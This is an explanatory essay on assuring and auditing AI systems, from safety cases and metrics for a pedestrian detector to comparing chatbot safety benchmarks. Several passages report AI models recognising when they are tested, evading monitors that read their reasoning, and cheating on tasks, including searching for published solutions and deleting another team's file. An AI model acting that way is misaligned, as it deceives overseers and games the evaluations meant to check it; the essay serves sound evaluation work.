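The strategy comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. Its six stages cover scope, model requirements, data, training, verification on unseen data, and installation in the finished product. Each stage has an argument template that system developers fill in. Researchers have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, emergency braking for pedestrians, and a program that recommends doses for sepsis patients. These trials suggest that the method is usable, but its developers are still evaluating how well it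 works. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for chatbots.

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a camera system that detects stop signs. The British Standards Institution published the example. Hawkins is also one of the developers of AMLAS, and the steps are much the same:

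| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Requirements for the component | It finds stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, reports a false one in at most 1 per cent of frames, and places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Requirements for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
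| Data | About 52,000 pictures from German roads, plus synthetic ones |
| Verification | The model reaches 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5 |

Each row depends on the one above it, and something can go wrong at every step down.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Requirements can only cover hazards that somebody thought of. Paterson and colleagues mention a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but new hazards still emerged during deployment. In one, the program marked too little on the map of the tissue but classified the sample correctly, so it would have passed a test that counted correct classifications.

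The first template in AMLAS explicitly assumes that earlier safety work has identified the right requirements for the model. AMLAS doesn't try to prove that the list of hazards is complete, so someone else has to show that.

Many hazards also arise outside the software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that complex systems often fail even though every part works as specified, because nobody foresaw how the parts would interact. It cites researchers who examined a program for monitoring prescription drugs and a face recognition system used in criminal justice. They also examined the people and organisations around the software, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

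The best reply is that safety requires a search thorough enough that the hazards it misses are probably rare, and a way of noticing those hazards later, but not a perfect list. In HAZOP, an established method, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased".

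For the pedestrian detector, "absent" leads to the rain and night tests, and "late" leads to the delay test. "Wrong" leads to no test, because none checks whether the detector places a person on the road or on the pavement. One word is enough to find a missing branch in a tree that looked sensible, but trying more words can't show that no other branch is missing.

### Tests that measure something else

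Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. The stop-sign example uses this one number to test three safety requirements, and it measures at least one of them poorly.

Hawkins measures the fit by dividing the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, but the safety requirement is in metres. If the car judged distance by the size of the box, a box 10 per cent too small in each direction would place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres, an error of nine metres when the requirement allows 1.2. The fit would still be 0.81, and testers commonly accept anything above 0.5.

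Hawkins agrees that the threshold of 0.90 needs a justification. The proposed check is to show that any model scoring below 0.90 would also violate the requirement to place signs within 1.2 metres. This would show only that the threshold isn't too strict. To show that it is strict enough, the developers have to show instead that any model reaching 0.90 meets the distance requirement.

A better check, which AMLAS also includes, is to simulate a system that only just meets the model's requirements and see whether it behaves safely. The simulation should include as many mistakes as the requirements permit, some of them in clusters. If a detector misses 5 per cent of frames at random, the car has dozens of other chances to detect each sign. A detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and always misses the twentieth also scores 95 per cent, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20 without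 stopping.

The gap between a metric and its requirement tends to widen when developers optimise for the metric. In Hawkins's example, developers train many candidate models and choose from those that do well on an internal test. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true score of 0.88, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.01. The highest measured score will average about 0.902, which is a pass. Hawkins therefore has people from outside the development team put together separate data for the final verification. This removes the inflation in the score as long as the developers don't repeatedly test new models on the same data.

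Fresh data doesn't help if developers raise the score by worsening something the score doesn't measure. A pedestrian detector will find more people if it reports every doubtful shape as a person, but the car will brake for shadows. The remedy is to pair metrics where improving one tends to worsen the other, as Hawkins does with missed and false stop signs.

Sometimes a whole audit measures the wrong thing, which benefits the company being audited. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend legitimacy to unethical practices. In its example, an auditor measures how accurately a dubious product predicts "criminality" without asking whether anyone should be predicting it at all, so even a correct, favorable result would leave that question unanswered.

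Researchers interviewed 35 people involved in AI auditing. Interviewees described companies blocking the publication of results or restricting an audit's scope, and one said that access usually goes to people willing to say nice things about the technology. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are. When a report says that a system passed every test, readers should still find out who chose the requirements and whether the auditors were free to publish a failure.

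### Systems that behave differently in use

Developers often train a model on one part of a data set and test it on the rest. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why a good score on the second part is weak evidence about real use. The score shows only that the model fits the data set. If the data set has no snow-covered signs, the test can't show how the model handles them.

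Testers of conventional software can rely on a few well-chosen cases because they understand how the program behaves between them. Doing this is much riskier with AI models, which according to Adelard have failed far from any expected edge case.

The stop-sign example has several gaps of this kind. Its pictures come from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use, but the pictures still lack some that it does, such as give-way signs with words on them, since German give-way signs have no words.

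The data should also represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage. The levels that Hawkins lists allow 1,728 combinations. Across 43 classes of sign, that is more than 74,000 cases, but there are some 52,000 pictures. Some combinations can't occur, but the developers would still have to create many of the others artificially. The final result is also hard to apply, because the model handles haze up to a level of 0.5, while the requirement grades fog as none, low, medium or high, and the example doesn't link the two scales.

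The maker can narrow the claim until the test supports it. For example, engineers could measure how far a driver can see at a haze level of 0.5 and allow the car to drive itself only in thinner fog. Hawkins mentions such a restriction as a possible outcome of verification. The car then needs a monitor that detects when the fog is too thick, and the monitor must be tested too. For the conditions the claim still covers, random samples from real use are the best evidence.

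Passing every test does not show that a system is safe if the system can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs that the model GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. These signs make passing a test weaker evidence of safety when the result depends on how the model chose to behave, such as whether it obeyed restrictions, though they don't prove that it behaved better because it was being evaluated. They matter less for tests of ability, unless the model has a reason to hide what it can do.

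One possible safeguard is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. However, the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Making tests more like ordinary work seems more promising, because tasks based on real work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. The forecasts still need checking against what happens after release.

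Companies can also know when they are being tested. According to Ojewale and colleagues, auditors who want to use a platform's official data interface often have to disclose what they intend to evaluate, which gives the company time to prepare. Auditors can avoid this by collecting data without the interface, though some of the study's interviewees feared legal action if they did.

### Parts that pass in systems that fail

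In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) names two failures of integration as primary causes: Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors. Testing the software alone could not have shown what those pilots would do.

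A review by Davis and colleagues, from August 2026, covers 58 publications on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together. Such audits are unusual. In one count the review cites, 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system. Even some of the 58 publications present results for a model as results for a system. One is presented as an audit of systems that classify skin cancer, but it measures only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds), so it can't show whether doctors act on the model's answers.

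The review distinguishes three places where integration can fail. For the pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

- Between components: the camera delivers pictures in a different format from those used in training.
- Between the system and its surroundings: drivers get so many false warnings that they switch the system off.
- Between AI systems: another company's route planner sends the car into streets where nobody has tested the detector.

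A tree needs separate leaves for such failures, and auditors have few examples to follow. Only six of the 58 publications assess compatibility between parts, five assess completeness and four assess human oversight. Nearly two-thirds propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. The searches ended in November 2024, so coverage may have improved since.

Merely installing a component can change it. In the AMLAS version of the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a slimmed-down software library, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The developers have to repeat the verification on that computer, because the model that passed earlier was slightly different.

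A system can also be safer than its parts. A pedestrian detector's camera can be allowed to miss 3 people in 100 because the radar catches most of the people the camera misses. The maker needs to test the whole car against each requirement that applies to the whole car. Aviation auditors follow this principle, according to Davis and colleagues.

Component tests remain necessary because a good result for the whole system can hide the loss of a safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards. An early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while variants with full production safeguards always refused.

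The complete product would therefore have passed a test, even though the model itself no longer refused as earlier pre-release models had. Little else would have stopped anyone who found a way around the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why even long testing of the finished car can't replace the arguments for its safety when failures have to be extremely rare. If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for as long again without one.

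For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation, even this modest assurance takes about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. The earlier figure of 340,000 years is for 95 per cent confidence.

Aircraft makers need much less testing because they also examine the design. Suppose this work makes them 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults. A method called conservative Bayesian inference then lets them use a period without failures to support a forecast about ten times as long. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failures are enough, and ten copies of the system running at the same time can complete them in six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports the forecast for the second. The method assumes that conditions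 stay the same, so a software update or a new environment can undermine the forecast.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently gain this kind of confidence in a trained network, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough. They prefer to trust the network less and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its mistakes. Adelard reaches a similar conclusion for nuclear plants. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this approach is limited, because a system that checks a self-driving car often has to see the road too, which usually requires another network.

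How much passing every test in the tree proves depends on how serious a failure would be. Tests on random samples from real use can provide much of the evidence where one failure in a thousand uses is tolerable, but not for a car's brakes, which must fail far less often.

### Reopening a claim after release

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires makers to keep checking their safety case while the product is in use. They do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a metric and a threshold, like a KPI, but is also tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a breach of the threshold means the claim is false. The maker then has to reopen the claim.

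Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Others give early warning, such as how often an emergency system has to step in. UL 4600 doesn't allow makers to rely only on counts of past harm.

For the pedestrian detector, one claim is that the camera finds at least 97 per cent of people in heavy rain. Nobody can count the people the car never noticed, but the maker can count those whom only the radar found. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the camera may miss 300, and the radar should catch 270 of them. The indicator is:

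*pedestrians found only by the radar in heavy rain ≤ 270 in 10,000*

Suppose the cars on the road record 410 in October. If the radar still catches nine in ten, the camera is missing about 456 and finds only 95.4 per cent. The report then changes step by step:

1. The original rain test keeps its pass, with its date and version number, because the result was correct for those pictures.
2. The auditor adds the October count beside it as a new leaf, with a fail. All children must pass, so the requirement on poor visibility fails, and so does the top node.
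3. The maker immediately limits the cars' speed in heavy rain.
4. Engineers look at the missed pedestrians and find that most were schoolchildren. The test pictures came from the summer holidays, so the claim that they represent heavy rain on those streets was false.
5. The developers train a new version, and testers check it on a fresh sample that includes term time. The auditor restores the pass once the new version has also stayed within the limit on the road.

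When a number is too high, its link to a claim in the safety case shows the maker which reasoning to repair and which verdicts to withdraw in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues warn that the maker's response may still come too late to prevent harm, and a large fleet leaves less time than a small one.

A count below the limit proves much less than a count above it. Suppose the camera gets worse and misses 600 people, and the radar is dirty and detects only four in ten of them. The radar detects 240, which is within the limit, so the indicator looks better than planned. But both sensors miss the other 360 people, when the maker had allowed for 30.

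Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators too, for example by checking whether losses occur without an earlier breach. It would be irresponsible to wait for pedestrians to be harmed, so the maker should also have people review a random sample of the cars' recordings and count everyone both sensors missed.

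## Comparing results across tests, versions and systems

Once the makers of the pedestrian detector have retrained it, several people may open its audit report with different questions. An engineer wants to know which weakness to work on next. The product manager wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. A city that is buying self-driving buses wants to know whether another company's detector is better than this one. All of them compare numbers, but each comparison is valid only if the testers kept certain things the same:

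| Comparison | What must stay the same | What the report must record |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests of one system | The version and its settings | For each test, the threshold and the reason for it, the uncertainty, how often the condition occurs, and what follows a mistake |
| Two versions on one test | The test cases, correct answers, scoring, instructions and testers' tools | Each version's result on each case |
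| Different systems | All the conditions for two versions, plus the safeguards, the number of attempts and the intended use | Which parts of each product the testers examined, and how they got access |

### How far a result is from its threshold

The engineer can't compare a delay in milliseconds with a percentage directly, but every result has a distance from its own threshold:

*distance = measured value − threshold*

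Where lower values are better, the two terms swap places, so a positive distance always means that the result is on the right side. Suppose the detector has these results:

| Test | Threshold | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found in heavy rain | at least 97 per cent | 98 per cent | 1 point |
| Pedestrians found at night | at least 90 per cent | 91 per cent | 1 point |
| Delay before detection | at most 300 ms | 280 ms | 20 ms |

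The detector passes by one percentage point both in rain and at night. In rain it misses 2 pedestrians in 100 and the threshold allows 3, while at night it misses 9 and the threshold allows 10. It uses two thirds of the allowed misses in rain and nine tenths at night, so a smaller relative increase in misses would make it fail at night.

The night result may also be less certain than the rain result. If the rain score comes from 5,000 pedestrians, its standard error is 0.2 points, and the distance is five times that. If the night score comes from only 400, a detector that really finds 89 per cent of pedestrians would still score 91 or more about one time in ten. Under TÜV Austria's method, which treats a system as inadequate until the data refute that, the night test would not count as a pass.

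Even when two distances are equal and certain, the risks can differ, because the distance doesn't include how often a condition occurs or what follows a mistake. Suppose a later version falls one percentage point short in both tests, and the fleet passes a million pedestrians a year at night and 100,000 in heavy rain. That shortfall means 10,000 extra misses at night and 1,000 in the rain. If the radar detects nine in ten of the pedestrians missed, that leaves 1,000 undetected at night and 100 in the rain. If spray also disturbs the radar, so that it detects only half, the figure for rain rises to 500.

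Harm doesn't grow in proportion to distance either. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. Those 28 centimetres make no difference to a pedestrian far down the road, but they can determine whether the car stops in time for someone who steps out at the edge of its braking distance.

If the makers derived every threshold from the same tolerated harm, such as a fixed number of unseen pedestrians a year, the engineer can rank tests by measured failure rate as a share of the rate allowed. Otherwise, estimating the harm behind each result is better, but this is possible only if the report states how often each tested situation occurs and what happens when the system fails in it.

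### Two versions on the same pictures

Suppose the testers show both versions of the detector the same 2,000 images, each with one pedestrian. The old version finds 95 per cent of them and the new one 93.5 per cent. The totals conceal some movement in both directions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,840 | 60 | 1,900 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
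| Total | 1,870 | 130 | 2,000 |

The new version loses 60 images and gains 30, a net loss of 30 images or 1.5 points. To see whether this could be chance, the testers calculate a standard error for the difference. With b for the images lost, c for those gained and n for all images, it is

*paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n*

This gives √(90 − 0.45) / 2,000, or 0.47 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 0.9 points either way, so the true drop is probably between 0.6 and 2.4 points.

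If the testers had used a different random sample of 2,000 images for each version, they would have needed another formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores:

*unpaired standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n)*

The result is 0.74 points, and the interval extends 1.4 points either way, from just above zero to 2.9, so the new version might be hardly worse. Pairing is more precise because both versions are tested on the same mixture of easy and hard images. With separate samples, one version may get more of the hard ones, and the testers would need about 4,800 images for each version to match the precision of pairing.

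The two percentages alone aren't enough for the paired calculation. The same totals could come from 30 losses and no gains, which gives an interval of ±0.5 points, or from 130 losses and 100 gains, which gives ±1.5 points. The auditor therefore has to keep each version's result on every image.

Those results also show who is affected. If the requirement is 90 per cent, both versions pass and the tree looks the same. But if 40 of the 60 newly missed pedestrians are children, the maker should probably not release the new version, and that would be true even if its total had gone up.

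Chatbots need an extra check because they can answer the same question differently each time. The testers should run the old version twice and count how many results change. If 80 of 2,000 change without any update, many of the 60 losses in a comparison like this one may be ordinary variation. The interval for the overall drop is still valid, but the developers shouldn't treat every lost case as damage from the update.

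### When the test changes with the version

Changing one sentence in the prompt can change how two versions of a system compare. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Fable in a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53 and 7 per cent. Fable 5.2's rate was lower by 23 percentage points without that line and by 46 with it.

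peralice describes these results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. If they hold up, the comparison without the extra line is the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody announces a test. A report needs the exact prompt for both versions, because a reader who saw only "57 per cent" and "7 per cent" would credit the new version with an improvement of 50 points.

Results also depend on the testers' tools. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without help from AI agents. On average, 4.0 per cent of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2 per cent with it. If a company audited its old version without the agents and its new version with them, the new version would seem more than three times as easy to break, even if the product had not changed.

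Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists who work on responsible AI in companies. The specialists wanted to know what an audit had covered and to be able to repeat successful attacks after a repair. They also thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation. Four interviews can't show what the profession wants, but these requests follow from the problem of comparing audits. For example, updating the agents between two audits changes the test.

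Sometimes a test has to change, for instance because its answer key contained errors. The testers can then run the old version of the system on the corrected test too. If they can no longer run that version, they should start a new series of results instead of plotting the old and new results as one line.

### Different systems under the same conditions

The city can use the paired formula to compare two makers' detectors if both process the same scenes. But each detector may depend on its own camera, and using pictures from only one camera could put the other maker's detector at a disadvantage. In a fairer test, the city would mount both cameras on one bus, drive it through the city, and record which pedestrians each complete system finds. This compares the products, so it can't show whose neural network is better.

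Testers of language models face the same choice between comparing products and comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index built from five evaluations. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers. This is meant to imitate what a motivated attacker would encounter, since an attacker could download an open model and run it without them. However, a bank that runs an open model behind its own filters can't use that score to judge its risk.

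The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If refusals count twice as much, a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 60 per cent of harmless ones scores 86, the same as a model that refuses 85 per cent and answers 88 per cent. A hospital and a software company might have good reasons to prefer different models. The index also deliberately omits bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, so a high score is not evidence about them.

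### From legal duties to benchmark scores

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare language models by their legal duties. It started from six ethical principles in the EU's AI Act, derived technical requirements from them, and linked these requirements to existing benchmarks. Each requirement has a tag for the legal category it applies to, such as high-risk systems, so a company can pick out its own duties. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by requirement and principle and ran them on 12 models.

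According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite had about 27 benchmarks, and none of the 12 models complied fully. The evidence behind this result varies greatly in quality. Guldimann and colleagues found the benchmarks for models' abilities comprehensive, but others, such as those for privacy, often simplistic and brittle. A good privacy score is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good score for general knowledge. Human agency and oversight, one of the six principles, had no technical requirement, so any average of the benchmark scores leaves it out. The researchers also stressed that their results had no legal force.

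The 12 models are now out of date, and the guidance has developed too. Guldimann and colleagues hoped to contribute to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, then in preparation. Buscemi and colleagues later used that code as one source for their mapping of the Act. Their mapping has seven checks for human agency and oversight, including whether a person can take control at any time and whether users can switch the AI off. All seven are controls rather than tests of behaviour, and they apply to a finished system or its maker's processes, while COMPL-AI measured models.

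A buyer can't rank the benchmark score of one company's model against another company's override button. The type and target labels in Buscemi and colleagues' mapping make it easier to see when two results differ in kind.

### Grades relative to another system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) groups hazards as physical, non-physical or dependent on context. These three groups contain 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and each category contains individual prompts. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts for each language. A group of specialised AI models classifies each answer as violating the rules or not, and people check a small share of these classifications.

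The chatbot gets a grade for each category and an overall grade. Most grades depend on how many violations it produces compared with a reference system. If the reference produced 240 violations in 12,000 answers, the scale would be:

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 119 |
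| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times as many | More than 720 |

Two chatbots with the grade "Good" can therefore differ by a factor of three. The grade also depends on the choice of reference. A chatbot with 216 violations is "Good" on this scale but would be only "Fair" if MLCommons switched to a reference with 120. A comparison over several years must therefore record the reference system and its version as well as the grades.

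An overall grade can also hide a dangerous weakness in one category. Suppose each category has 1,000 prompts and the reference produces 20 violations in each. A chatbot that gives 100 harmful answers about self-harm and none about anything else would be graded "Very Good" overall but "Poor" on self-harm. Anyone choosing a chatbot for a school should look at the category grades first.

Mistakes by the evaluator can change a chatbot's grade. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers and 3 per cent of the reference's actually violate the rules, which should earn the chatbot a "Very Good". If the evaluator also wrongly flags 1 in 100 acceptable answers, the measured rates are 1.99 and 3.97 per cent. The chatbot then appears to have slightly more than half as many violations as the reference, and its grade drops to "Good". With this evaluator, even a perfect chatbot could not get an "Excellent".

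MLCommons has a draft jailbreak version of its safety test, which uses the same hazards and grading logic. Of 39 systems, three earned "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent" in the ordinary test, and none earned better than "Good" under attack. No system did better under attack than without one. The results are anonymous, so they describe the state of the field but don't help a buyer choose a system. MLCommons warns that its evaluator still makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. Both tests use single questions and answers, so they can't detect a chatbot that starts giving unsafe answers only after a long conversation.

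### What a cheating rate averages

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker sorts 17 benchmarks into nine risk areas. Four cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and five cover general risks, such as data protection and bias. Gray Swan publishes a separate figure for each benchmark, which avoids having to decide how much weight to give protection against biological weapons relative to honesty.

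*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent.

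The average gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats once in 25 runs in every scenario. A company could keep the first model away from that one task, but it would have to supervise the second all the time. The average also treats all forms of cheating alike. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. This counts the same as a harmless trick to raise an automatic score. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

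Small differences in the ranking may not be real, though the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to doubt. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 per cent, is just outside that interval, but its own rate is uncertain too. Since all the models face the same 25 scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would give a clearer answer, for the same reason that pairing helps with images.

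A model's cheating rate depends on the benchmark. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1 per cent. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice works on, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models, reports rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent. This doesn't show that its worst model, DeepSeek-R1, is more honest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the tasks offered different temptations to cheat.

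The number of attempts matters just as much when a benchmark measures attacks. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed about 76 per cent of the time against Astra and almost always against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but a rate for one attempt still can't be compared directly with another laboratory's rate for a hundred.

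Coverage also differs between models. In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results in the tracker and Gemini 4 Neon had eight, so averaging each model's available results would compare the models on different sets of tests. The ranking also changes with the subject. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

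Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Buyers should know about these commercial ties, as they should with any auditor.

### Cheating can distort other rankings

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how cheating can distort a test of ability. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. It made some models' scores up to five times too high, so a ranking by pass rate partly reflected how much each model cheated.

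Giving every model the same strict instructions didn't make the comparison fair. The cheating rate across the models fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the harshest prompt, but four models cheated more when told not to. The testers could tell which models had solved a task only by reading the records of the runs. A report that compares abilities should therefore give the pass rate before and after the records are checked for cheating.

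Rates of cheating are hard to compare across reports that use different denominators. Kouremetis compares an earlier count by the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs, with the new study, in which 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. As a share of all runs in the new study, the cheated passes come to about 15 per cent, which is still far more than 0.3 per cent but less than half of 37.1 per cent.

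### Reporting standards and shared formats

STREAM and Audit Cards, both from 2025, are meant to make such differences visible. STREAM concentrates on the measurement, and Audit Cards adds the circumstances of the evaluation. Neither requires everyone to use the same test, so two reports can follow both standards fully and still be impossible to compare, though the reader would be able to tell why.

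Published reports often omit information needed to compare their results. The 20 reports graded for Audit Cards disclosed so little about access that a reader comparing two of them usually couldn't have known whether one evaluator had seen the inside of the model and the other only its answers. Even a report that fills in every field of a form can lack an important check, such as an audit for cheating. Kouremetis found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench without such an audit.

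Shared categories at the top of the tree help readers quickly find the corresponding parts of different websites, but the tests under a shared heading may have little in common. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published a common list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners. It has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Gray Swan's website uses almost the same names for its five general risk areas. Under human-AI interaction, however, Artificial Analysis has no test yet, while Gray Swan measures flattery and manipulative design.

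At the bottom of the tree, a shared format has to preserve individual results. For the two versions of the pedestrian detector, it could be as simple as this:

| Image | Version | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 4.2 | 1 | found |
| 0417 | 4.3 | 1 | missed |
| 0418 | 4.2 | 1 | missed |
| 0418 | 4.3 | 1 | found |

With 4,000 such rows, anyone could reconstruct the 60 losses and 30 gains and calculate the paired interval. The rows would need to come with the usual record of the test and state whether a higher or lower score is better. Gray Swan already lets people download the data behind its charts under an open licence and gives a measurement date for each chart.

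Gray Swan and MLCommons keep test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. They could still publish a result for each question, identified by a permanent number, without revealing the wording. Outsiders would still have to trust that the questions are good, but they could compare two systems question by question and notice if the set of questions had changed.

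## What regulators and engineers need from the same report

A regulator reads an audit report to find out whether the company has met each of its duties, on whose word, and how confident the auditor is. An engineer wants to know which test failed, on which data, and how to run it again. A company could write a separate document for each of them, but the two would soon disagree, because someone would correct a score in one and forget the other. A single tree can serve both if they read it to different depths:

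| Question | Where the reader looks | What the auditor must record there |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: has the company met each duty? | Top levels | Verdict and summary rule |
| Regulator: on whose word? | Beside each leaf | Who ran the test or examined the documents, and who checked the result |
| Regulator: how confident is the auditor? | Front page | Assurance level, access, and anything the auditor couldn't examine |
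| Engineer: which test failed? | Leaves | Result and threshold |
| Engineer: on which data? | Record behind the leaf | Stored copy of the data and outputs |
| Engineer: how can I repeat it? | Record behind the leaf | System version, settings and test script |

### A sample report from Singapore

AI Verify is a Singaporean toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) is a 71-page sample of the report it produces, about an invented company's model for predicting whether loan applicants will default. The report sorts 11 principles into five focus areas and examines them in two ways. In a technical test, software measures how the model behaves. In a process check, the company answers yes, no or not applicable, and a yes means that it has documents to prove it. The layout is a tree:

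- Transparency about the use of AI
  - Transparency: 8 process checks
- Understanding how the model reaches decisions
  - Explainability: 1 process check, 1 technical test
  - Repeatability and reproducibility: 15 process checks
- Safety and resilience
  - Safety: 9 process checks
  - Security: 14 process checks
  - Robustness: 7 process checks, 1 technical test
- Fairness
  - Fairness: 10 process checks, 1 technical test
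  - Data governance
- Management and oversight
  - Accountability
  - Human agency and oversight
  - Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being

The last four principles share the remaining 21 of the 85 process checks.

The page for each principle gives the company's reasons, the criteria it hasn't fully met, what the gaps mean and what to do about them. A regulator can follow this without knowing statistics. Engineers get charts of the test results, and the summary page gives them the file names of the model and the test data.

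That summary page also reports that three out of three technical tests ran successfully. This means only that the software finished, but a regulator in a hurry could read it as three passes. Eight pages later, the robustness test shows that the model was right for 50 per cent of the applicants in the original data and 26 per cent after the software altered the data. The explanation on that page describes the drop as large but doesn't mention that the model did no better than a coin toss on the original data.

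A second problem appears only when the reader compares two branches. The explainability test lists gender and race among the eight factors that together account for all of the model's predictions, but the fairness test covers only gender. A tree with a leaf for each sensitive factor would show race as "not tested", and a regulator would probably ask about that gap first.

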